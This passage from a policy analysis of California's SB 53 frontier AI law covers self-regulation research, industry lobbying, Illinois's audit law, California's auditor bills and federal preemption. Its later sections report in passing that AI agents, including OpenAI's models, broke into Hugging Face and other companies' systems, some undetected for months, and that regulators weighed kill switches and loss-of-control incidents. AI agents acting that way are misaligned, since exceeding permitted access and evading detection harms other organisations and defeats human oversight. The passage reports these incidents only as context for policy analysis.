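Like SB 53, Responsible Care lets each company set its own targets and does not require an outside check. King and Lenox worried that a shared code could act as a "smoke screen," because companies that adopt it look alike from outside. SB 53 similarly gives Alder and Birch the same legal status, although anyone who reads their frameworks can tell them apart.

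Unlike membership in the trade association, compliance with SB 53 is compulsory. The law covers every large developer, so a bad company can't join to improve its image. The attorney general can also fine a company that breaks its own framework, whereas the trade association relied mostly on embarrassment.

American nuclear plant operators set up their own safety institute, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful. King and Lenox point out that the institute had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." The institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders." California's attorney general is an outsider who can seek sanctions, but SB 53 does little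 to keep him informed.

Responsible Care grew stronger over time. By 2002 the industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security program with third-party verification, according to a defender of the program quoted in the Duke Chronicle (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the program. A weak scheme can therefore improve after outsiders show that it is failing, but King and Lenox could show this only because a law required every plant to report its emissions.

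### Figures that outsiders can use

That law created the Toxics Release Inventory. Since 1987, American manufacturing plants above a certain size have had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency how much of each listed chemical they release, and the agency publishes the figures. The inventory sets no limit on releases, so in that respect it is more purely a transparency measure than SB 53.

During the ten years that King and Lenox studied, the chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50 percent. There is no record of what similar plants would have done without the inventory, so supporters of disclosure could cite this drop but couldn't use it to show what the inventory achieved. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the main causes were public pressure and more efficient production. Published figures may well have added to that public pressure.

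Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, found evidence that companies cut toxic releases in response to a growing threat of tougher regulation. The paper used membership in conservation groups to measure this threat. If disclosure also works through the threat of regulation, it depends on someone being able to act on what companies disclose.

In their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argued that transparency policies work when people use the information in their ordinary decisions and the companies that disclose it notice and respond. A grade in a restaurant window works well because diners see it as they choose where to eat. Few people read a safety framework before they open a chatbot. Large business customers, insurers and investors have more reason to read one, so if SB 53 changes developers' conduct without state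 action, it will most likely do so through them.

| Scheme | Compulsory? | Who sets the safety standard? | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Only for members of the trade association | Each company, within shared codes | Little from the program itself |
| Nuclear operators' institute | No, but a federal regulator stood behind it | The industry, alongside federal rules | The regulator could inspect a plant and order a shutdown |
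| Toxics Release Inventory | Yes | Nobody | The amount of each listed chemical that each plant releases |
| SB 53 | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million | Each company | Frameworks and summaries of risk assessments, but not incident reports |

SB 53 resembles the inventory in its legal force, but its content is closer to that of Responsible Care. Its incident reports are the nearest equivalent to toxic release figures because they record events rather than a company's plans. But the reports are confidential, so researchers attempting a study like King and Lenox's could compare developers' promises but would have no official data for comparing their safety records.

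### Whether modest rules satisfy people

Maxwell and colleagues also built a model of how self-regulation can prevent a law. In the model, companies restrain themselves just enough that the public no longer finds it worth the effort to fight for more.

Suppose a strict pollution law would be worth $10 million to a town, but campaigning for it would cost $6 million, leaving the town $4 million ahead. If the local factories voluntarily make cuts worth $5 million, the law would add only another $5 million. That is less than the campaign would cost, so the town doesn't campaign. The town ends up $1 million better off than if it had won the law, and the factories avoid the stricter rules. Maxwell and colleagues worked out the conditions under which voluntary cuts like these leave nobody worse off.

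If the town overestimates the value of the cuts and they are worth only $1 million, it has given up a campaign that would have left it $3 million better off. The legitimation argument depends on people making the same kind of mistake about SB 53. Those who understand that the law does little have no reason to demand less than before, unless they think the remaining improvement isn't worth the fight.

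Even a fair bargain can cause delays. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) found in a theoretical model that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

Experiments have tested whether people make the mistake. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) asked voters, environmental activists and government officials about strict rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described voluntary steps companies might take and asked again. Fairly modest steps reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, and support fell most when every company in the industry took part.

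Malhotra (2019) reported simulations based on this work in which the side that wanted strict rules prevailed in 68 percent of cases without any self-regulation. When every company made a weak promise, such as using 30 percent recycled plastic, the figure fell to 16 percent. If every company instead promised 70 percent, it fell only a little further, to 4 percent.

The experiments should worry SB 53's supporters more than the record of Responsible Care does, because people cared mainly about how many companies took part and much less about how much each one did. SB 53 makes every large developer publish a framework but lets each decide how demanding to make it. If the public reacts to AI companies as Malhotra's subjects did to plastic packaging, participation by every large developer will do the most to reassure people, even though the law leaves out much of what would justify that reassurance.

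A later study, *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023), casts doubt on the effect. It reports two experiments with more than 2,800 participants chosen to represent the American population. Reading about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste did not significantly change support for a law on bottle deposits. Reading about Walmart's efforts to protect bees from insecticides increased support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. When Kim and colleagues repeated part of the earlier research, they found no effect in the full sample, but support fell by less than 2 points among participants who had passed a check on whether they took in the information.

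The researchers also found signs that the effect was so small because two reactions roughly canceled out. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts were more inclined to think that someone was already fixing the problem, which was associated with less support for regulation. They were also more inclined to think that Walmart would not oppose a law, which was associated with more support.

Neither group of researchers tested the effect of a law. A law might reassure people more than a company's pledge because it comes from the government, or it might persuade them that the industry can be regulated. The evidence suggests that the effect on ordinary voters is small at most in realistic cases. It is less reassuring about officials, whom Malhotra and colleagues studied but Kim and colleagues did not.

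### How the industry shaped the laws

The legitimation argument would be stronger if companies had wanted these laws for the calming effect critics describe. OpenAI's record is the best evidence, because the company opposed strict rules and later spoke openly about its strategy.

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Read literally, the proposal required only a signature. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code. Lehane argued that duplicate rules would waste effort and that federal experts could run tests that no state could. The enacted law includes a much narrower provision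 that lets California accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting.

OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had earlier supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, Fortune (2025) reported. When Congress did not pass one, OpenAI's Chris Lehane turned to what he calls "reverse federalism," in which large states copy one another's laws until they amount to a national standard. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, describes this as backing "permissive AI policies in the largest states."

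Lehane explained the plan in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026), saying that states such as California were going to regulate AI anyway and that the only question was how. He modeled the plan on the technology industry's success with data privacy, where lobbyists had won nearly identical state laws. Privacy advocates disliked those laws, particularly because they prevented people from suing over violations. Lehane also said that the government's role "gives confidence to the public about the nature of this technology." This matches the calming effect that critics attribute to SB 53, although Lehane was arguing that strong rules would earn that confidence.

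Politico reported that the California and New York laws "largely reflect the company's preferred policies" after substantial input from OpenAI's lobbyists. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that OpenAI had worked to weaken SB 1047 and SB 53, and that it had also weakened New York's act, mostly by pressing Hochul to bring it close to California's. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had engineered his decisions and said that nobody had "an outsized seat at this table."

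Lehane has a reason to exaggerate his influence and Calvin to blame his opponent, but they broadly agree that OpenAI shaped the laws through the two governors. Their agreement doesn't show that OpenAI was responsible for any particular cut to SB 53.

Companies also disagreed with one another. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, while OpenAI later listed the law among those it "has supported." A company can support a law after trying to weaken the bill, since it may sincerely prefer the mild version to both the strict version and a patchwork of other states' rules.

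Industry money also went to opponents of such laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of political action committees. That was about a third of the network's funding, according to the Revolving Door Project. By May 2026 the network had spent well over $1 million against the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act. The donations came from the Brockmans, not OpenAI, but a legislator in another state could still conclude that sponsoring an AI safety law is risky. That would weaken future laws even if voters' views stayed the same.

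### Why OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53

On August 21, 2026, a month after OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no other major AI lab had yet called for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

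The request went beyond disclosure, since monitoring and cybersecurity require a company to act, not just describe what it does. But it was limited to the kind of incident that had just embarrassed OpenAI, and neither change would have made the company liable for harm or let the state stop a release.

The simplest explanation for OpenAI's shift is that the evidence had changed. On July 15, the day before Hugging Face announced the break-in, Lehane (2026) warned states against "policy creep" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* and said they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. OpenAI then learned what its agents had done and announced that its coming model Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Five weeks after Lehane's warning, the company was asking a state for technical safeguards. In September Lehane gave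 the "recent jump in capabilities" as the reason for endorsing some California bills that OpenAI had not backed before.

However, OpenAI had begun to change its position before the hack. In May it endorsed an Illinois bill that required outside audits. This surprised Calvin, who had expected it to push for a law without them. He thought OpenAI might have realized "that some stuff was not working" and deliberately changed its approach. So the hack explains the content and timing of the August request better than it explains the company's broader change in position.

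Reputation probably played a part too. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that the request could help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it favored safe development after its models had broken into another company. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A company in that position gains from looking responsible, and asking for a rule puts little burden on it if legislators never pass the rule.

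Some observers suspected a third motive, to burden rivals. Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a company of OpenAI's size could absorb the cost of new safeguards more easily than its competitors could. OpenAI said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

This motive explains less than it seems to. SB 53 already exempts smaller companies from its heaviest duties, and Lehane wrote in September that federal safety rules should leave out start-ups and small developers. If California used the same cutoff, the new duties would fall mainly on Google, Anthropic, Meta and others that can also afford them. They would do more harm to a fast-growing developer just above the cutoff. OpenAI would also gain in a less sinister way, because its rivals would have to pay for safeguards that it was already paying for and they might not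 be.

These explanations are compatible, and we can't tell from the public record how much each one mattered. More important for the legitimation argument, OpenAI did not treat SB 53 as having settled the issue. If the law had reduced the demand for regulation, the company would have had less reason to offer more.

### Demand for regulation in 2026

State legislators remained interested in regulating AI after California and New York acted. By May 2026, lawmakers across the country had introduced hundreds of new AI bills and governors had signed dozens, according to Politico, which also described growing public opposition to AI. In September, Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported that OpenAI was "facing a wave of state legislative efforts" and hiring more people to deal with them. California's legislature passed further AI bills that year, and Illinois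 lawmakers approved a requirement for outside audits, which had been dropped from SB 53.

This is strong evidence against the claim that a weak law ends demand for regulation, but weaker evidence that SB 53 did not reduce it at all, because nobody knows how much demand there would have been without the law. Models became much more capable during 2026, and some broke into other organizations' computers, which would have alarmed people under almost any law. Many of the new bills also dealt with other subjects, such as children's use of chatbots, and SB 53 gave no one reason to think those problems were solved.

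New York gives the critics a better case. When Hochul cut back the RAISE Act, she could point to California's SB 53 as a reasonable alternative, and OpenAI could urge her to match it. SB 53 may therefore have weakened New York's act even though public demand for a stronger one remained. But that depends on what Hochul would have done without SB 53. She might have signed a version closer to the original, or she might have vetoed the bill, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047 when he had no milder law to copy.

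## The argument that disclosure is a first step to stronger law

A legislature that regulates a new industry must decide whom the law covers, which harms count and which office receives the reports. Once one state has done this, another can copy those decisions and debate only what to require. Defenders of SB 53 consider this one of the law's main benefits. They say the law gives later legislators definitions that have survived political opposition, officials who know the subject, and evidence of what goes wrong.

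MultiState, which tracks state legislation, made this argument from the start. In October 2025 it called SB 53 a small step that "lays a foundation for policymakers to build from." A year later Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and their colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment called it "a critical first step" that had already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They think legislators risk entrenching a bad policy if they write a rule too early and leaving people exposed if they write it too late. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence in the meantime.

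Comparing the texts shows fairly easily whether later laws reuse parts of SB 53. It is much harder to show that SB 53 brought stronger law sooner, because that depends on what legislators would have done without it. By December 2026, Illinois had enacted a stronger law, and California had enacted two laws about auditors that put no new duty on AI developers. California's other proposals were still recommendations or bills.

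### Illinois makes developers hire an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The state Senate had passed it 52 to 5 on May 21 and the House 110 to 0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Most of the act follows California's and New York's laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as one regulatory template that amounts to a de facto national standard.

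The main addition is an annual audit. A company must hire an independent third party to check its compliance, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The law firm Cooley calls the change a move "from transparency to verification" in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks compliance with one section of the law, which covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and misleading statements. The auditor may see the unredacted documents. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied," explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority.

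The audit does not cover incident reporting, which is in a different section of the act. An auditor could check whether a company followed its own procedures for handling incidents, because the framework has to describe them. But the act does not require the auditor to decide whether the company should have reported a particular incident to the state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of compliance with the act's obligations in general, which is broader than what the text requires.

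The audit would make a real difference at Alder. If the company skipped the pathogen test it had promised to run, it would have to explain why to an auditor with access to its records. Birch would pass because it promised less. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the requirement "relatively modest" because the auditor compares a company with its own framework and does not judge whether its safeguards are adequate. The center also warns that nobody can meaningfully audit a vague commitment. The review of internal controls might help a little at Birch, where an auditor could report that the executive in charge of the framework has no power to enforce it.

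The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The company may also limit auditors' note-taking and require them to work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials get only the redacted copy, even if they ask for more, whereas SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the full text. A company that fails to get an audit can owe up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

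Industry groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress called the requirement premature because there were no certified auditors, settled methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU center answers that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will create demand for the missing expertise. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill. New York had removed a similar requirement from the RAISE Act during months of negotiation, so Illinois could have dropped its requirement too.

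### California regulates auditors before requiring audits

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills on who may check an AI company's work. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state recognize independent verification organizations, which are private bodies with the expertise to assess AI models for safety. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the registry must exist by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may audit the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

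Neither law requires a developer to hire anyone. Senator Jerry McNerney describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a company's liability if someone later sues over harm from an AI system. The audit therefore gives a careful company some help in court but no immunity.

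These laws respond to California's failure to require independent audits of AI. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) observed that the state had never enacted such a requirement, despite numerous attempts. Audit requirements had been removed from SB 53, a bill on companion chatbots, and a bill on AI in health care. The committee quoted a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent," and concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could audit and by what standards.

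If the committee was right, SB 813 and AB 1405 remove the obstacle, and a later legislature can require audits from a profession that already exists. Modest laws would then have prepared the way for a stronger one. However, the industry letter opposed AB 1405, which would supply some of the missing rules. The Chamber also opposed SB 813 unless legislators amended it, arguing that the seven-member commission in that version could not have enough expertise. The final law gives the work to the state's Government Operations Agency instead. Another trade association, the Business Software Alliance, objected that California was acting before national and international standards were ready. Companies that do not want audits will probably find another objection once the registry is open.

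### An order, a report and a bill

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*. It told the Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027 and to get the auditor registry under way by December 1, 2027, thirteen months before the statutory date. It also gave the agency until November 16 to study at least four changes to the state's AI safety laws:

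- Large frontier developers would have to let verification organizations work on site and carry out periodic audits.
- Verification organizations would check companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.
- Frontier models would need a "kill switch," which a verification organization would test on an ongoing basis.
- The definition of a critical safety incident would expand to cover loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer.

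A governor can't amend a statute by executive order, so companies have no duty to do any of this yet.

The agency's report came out on November 18, with advice from four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, co-author of the proposal for licensed private regulators. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the recommendations, which went further than the order. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and outsiders would test models throughout training, development and deployment. In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut a model down immediately. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

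State-set standards would change the most for a company like Birch, because it would no longer write the rules an auditor checks it against. The cap on self-improvement has attracted more attention, but accounts of it differ. Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the report for including a ban, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The governor's office describes only a power to impose a cap, which a future official might never use.

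Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so most of this depends on his successor, Xavier Becerra, and the Legislature. Becerra promised to move quickly and said trust has to come from verification, "not pinky promises." AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, wanted Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the first bill, AB 1, on December 7. According to her *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), the bill would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before releasing it or using it internally. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers, which would avoid the problem of companies choosing their own auditors. Cal OES could issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or disclose information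 about one. Developers would have to report an incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

AB 1 would also change which companies have the heaviest duties. It would define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, instead of one with revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up with no customers would therefore count as large if it spent that much. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that the bill would cover more companies and extend the rules to model development.

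Bauer-Kahan's summary does not mention a ban on releasing a model that does badly in its assessment. An emergency order might block such a release in a crisis. Otherwise, AB 1 could require Birch to run its pathogen test but let Birch decide what to do about the result.

### Which parts of SB 1047 have come back

| Part of SB 1047 | Where it has returned | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual outside audits | Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 |
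| State rules for auditors | SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, though California requires no AI company to hire an auditor |
| Testing before release or internal use | AB 1 and the November report | Bill and recommendation |
| Reports of dangerous incidents that injured nobody | AB 1 and the November report | Bill and recommendation |
| Ability to shut a model down | The November report | Recommendation |
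| A safety standard that companies do not write themselves | The November report | Recommendation |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Not in the new laws or the official summaries of the report and AB 1 | Not revived |
| Liability for harm, enforced by the attorney general | Not in the new laws or the official summaries of the report and AB 1 | Not revived |

The Illinois audit is the only enacted measure in the table that puts a new duty on AI developers. It is weaker than the audit in SB 1047, which would have checked compliance with a law that included a duty of reasonable care, because the Illinois auditor has no such standard to apply.

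Some of the proposals go beyond SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but the state would have needed a court order to make them do it. It did not place evaluators inside companies or address AI that designs its successors. The official proposals now rely less on liability, which was one of the most disputed parts of the bill in 2024, and more on inspection and emergency powers.

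### Whether SB 53 or the summer's incidents led to this

Illinois legislators voted on SB 315 in May, and Governor Pritzker signed it ten days before Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems, so the hack can't explain the law. Alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model that spring may have helped the bill pass.

Much of the Illinois text comes from California's SB 53. The two laws define a frontier model, a large frontier developer, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident in nearly identical words, and both require the framework to cover the same ten topics. Other parts come from New York's law, including the 72-hour reporting deadline, the ownership statements, the fees to cover the cost of oversight and the higher fine for repeat violations. *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (Illinois Senate GOP, 2026) describes the law as "modeled after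 similar laws in California and New York."

LegiScan dates SB 315 to January 2025, eight months before Newsom signed SB 53, but the bill's title was the placeholder "BUSINESS-TECH." The amendments that apparently turned it into an AI law began on May 11, 2026.

The audit clause, the strongest part of the Illinois law, seems to have a different origin. It closely resembles the one in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Both require a developer to keep the full report for as long as it offers the model plus five years. The Illinois clause also resembles one that California legislators cut from a draft of SB 53. This weakens the case for passing a modest law as a first step, because later legislators can also borrow text from a failed bill.

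Illinois probably would have considered some AI safety bill even without SB 53. The sponsor of SB 315, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, justified it by the catastrophic risks of AI and wanted Illinois to "lead the nation," as quoted in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. She could have started from SB 1047, New York's original bill or the European code of practice, but a unanimous House vote seems less likely in that case. By May 2026 California already required the largest developers to do most of what SB 315 required, so the audit was the main new burden left to fight over. SB 53 probably made the Illinois law easier to pass, even though it lacked that law's most important part, the audit.

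The copying also spread SB 53's weaknesses. Illinois defines a critical safety incident with the same thresholds for death, injury and damage, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would be no easier to classify there than in California. Illinois also copied the narrow definition of a covered employee, although it separately amended its general whistleblower law to protect people who report violations of the act in good faith. From 2029 state officials must report annually and recommend any updates, but the legislature would still have to pass them.

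In California, work on the two auditor laws began before Newsom signed SB 53. BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025) dates McNerney's bill to February 2025, and its original version would have had the attorney general designate private regulators for AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) was ready for a hearing in July 2025. In June 2026, before the hack became public, the two legislators announced that they were combining their efforts, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). The bills would probably have existed without SB 53 or the incidents, though the incidents may have made them easier to sign.

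Some of the industry had also moved toward supporting stronger law. In 2024 Anthropic expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought nobody yet knew what form it should take. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation." His essay, which the Assembly committee quotes, proposes that government be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, much as aviation regulators can ground airplanes. He argued that once-abstract risks were "clearly here." He said growing capabilities had persuaded him, and he reached that view independently of the hack.

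The order, the November report and AB 1 are different because the officials behind them cite the incidents openly. Newsom's order refers to AI agents that hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months," and to people who apparently tried to use AI to make bioweapons. Bauer-Kahan introduces AB 1 by pointing out that nobody is sure whether the attack on Hugging Face met SB 53's reporting threshold.

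Her explanation also counts against the claim that SB 53 would supply the evidence for later law. She writes that much of what people know about the recent incidents comes from AI companies' voluntary reporting. She introduced AB 1 more than three weeks before the state's first annual summaries under SB 53 were due. Officials may have learned something from confidential filings, but the evidence they cite publicly came mostly from companies that chose to disclose it, from Hugging Face, and from investigations under other laws.

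SB 53 supplied the structure that the proposals build on. In his order, Newsom asked for outside checks on documents that SB 53 already requires developers to produce, and for a broader version of one of the law's definitions. AB 1 would give emergency powers to Cal OES, the office that already receives the incident reports. The agency finished its 2026 recommendations in about two months, whereas the expert group that Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 took almost nine. The agency was faster partly because it could use the earlier group's work and was under more pressure. But it also had an existing law to amend and did not have to start by working out what a frontier model was.

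Without SB 53, the hack would have shown that California had no frontier safety law. Legislators might have taken longer to agree on a response, or they might have revived all of SB 1047, including the liability that AB 1's summary leaves out. SB 53 therefore seems more likely to have sped up California's response than to have strengthened it.

It is also too early to call the response a success. AB 1's embedded evaluators are at about the stage SB 53's audits had reached in July 2025, with many hearings ahead, and California legislators have repeatedly removed audit requirements from AI bills before passing them. Since July 2025, though, OpenAI and Anthropic have supported an audit law in another state, and the Secure AI Project and Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53 and are co-sponsoring AB 1, can now point to real incidents.

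### The years since the veto

Critics can accept that SB 53 led to something better and still object to the delay. If Newsom had signed SB 1047 in September 2024, it would ordinarily have taken effect in January 2025, with audits from January 2026, two years before Illinois's audits start. According to Moses, a California bill usually takes effect the January after it passes, so if legislators pass AB 1 in 2027, its duties will normally begin in January 2028. California's requirement to assess models before release would then start three years later than it could have under SB 1047. In the meantime, AI agents, once a hypothetical threat, have broken into other companies' systems.

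This is a strong objection to Newsom's veto, but less clearly one to SB 53, which came after it. Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each house, including 54 votes in the Assembly, where SB 1047 had received 48. Winshell's criticism that California weakened SB 53 after industry lobbying is separate, since legislators could still have chosen the earlier draft in 2025. But that draft's audits would not have started until 2030, two years after those in Illinois, so restoring them would not have made up the lost time.

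Defenders of the gradual approach reply that SB 1047 might never have worked as intended. Companies could have challenged it in court, and a judge might have suspended parts of it for years. The Trump administration has been hostile to state AI laws, and Moses expects federal resistance to any binding safety requirement. These risks reduce the value of what California gave up, but AB 1 faces them too. Levi and colleagues point out that Illinois passed its audit requirement despite strong opposition from the administration. The chance that a court might strike down a safety duty is a reason to draft it carefully, but only a weak reason to wait.

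The other reply is that SB 1047 would already be out of date. The bill had nothing specific on recursive self-improvement, and its exception for evaluations might have covered OpenAI's tests. But legislators could have amended it in 2026, just as they now propose to amend SB 53. Anyone who argues that a modest law can serve as a foundation has to explain why a stronger law could not have served equally well.

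Politics may explain why OpenAI, which fought SB 1047 in 2024, was endorsing audits by 2026. On this account, a modest law gave companies time to get used to regulation, while a strict one might have driven them to spend more on getting Congress to override the states. Nobody can test this directly. A simpler explanation for the companies' change of position is that their models had gained new capabilities, which would have happened under either law.

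Supporters of AB 1 could add an urgency clause so that the bill takes effect before January 2028. The clause would need a two-thirds vote in each house, and SB 1047 fell six votes short of two-thirds in the Assembly.

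## Whether federal preemption turns the floor into a ceiling

SB 53 works as a floor only while states are free to require more. Illinois did so by adding the audits that California had dropped. Congress could take away that freedom through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can specify which state laws to displace. Even if it doesn't, courts may infer preemption when a company can't obey both laws, when a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do, or when federal rules cover a subject so thoroughly that they leave no room for state rules. Congress can also set a minimum and let states exceed it, as it does with the minimum wage. SB 53 itself sets a ceiling for local government by barring California's cities and counties from adopting their own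 rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

A president can't displace a state law by executive order. They can tell federal officials to sue a state, attach conditions to grants or write regulations, but only as far as the Constitution or an act of Congress allows.

### The December 2025 order

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump's executive order of December 11, told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" ones. States with laws on that list would lose access to the part of their federal broadband money that does not go to building networks. Other agencies could make grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law while the grant lasted.

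The order also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Of the order's steps, this one most directly targets laws like SB 53, but an agency can preempt state law only within the powers Congress gave it. The FCC regulates communications, and it would struggle to show that its authority covers an AI developer's plans for preventing bioterrorism.

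The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further, on a different theory. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if EPIC is wrong, the theory fits SB 53 poorly. In his order, Trump asked the FTC to address state laws that make models alter truthful outputs, and SB 53 doesn't regulate the content of model outputs.

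The task force could argue in court that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) by upholding a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. In a note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025) expected the order to face legal hurdles.

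The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 by the end of November 2026. The only Justice Department suit against a state AI law that Broadband Breakfast mentions concerned Colorado's 2024 act, which dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's xAI also sued over that act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements." Colorado's legislators had already been reconsidering the act before Trump's order, so the suits don't fully explain the change. But a threatened state may weaken its own law before it knows whether the threat is legally sound.

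### From a broad ban to a narrower one

Only Congress can settle the matter, and the White House sent it recommendations on March 20, 2026. They called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which CSIS says would preempt existing and future state AI laws. The December order had told the officials drafting the recommendations to exempt state laws on child safety, data centers and the government's own use of AI. It made no such exception for laws on catastrophic risk.

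On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Grande (2026) reported in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* that it would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

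The ban did not cover state laws on how people use or deploy AI, and it preserved "common law remedies," as The Hill's *House lawmakers introduce draft for national AI framework* (2026) reported. A victim could therefore still have sued a developer for negligence. But the federal rules that would have replaced the state ones were modest. They relied on private audits after training and gave no agency the power to block a model's release, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

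For those three years, the federal rules on developing models would have been a ceiling as well as a floor. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). LawAI also thought Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step."

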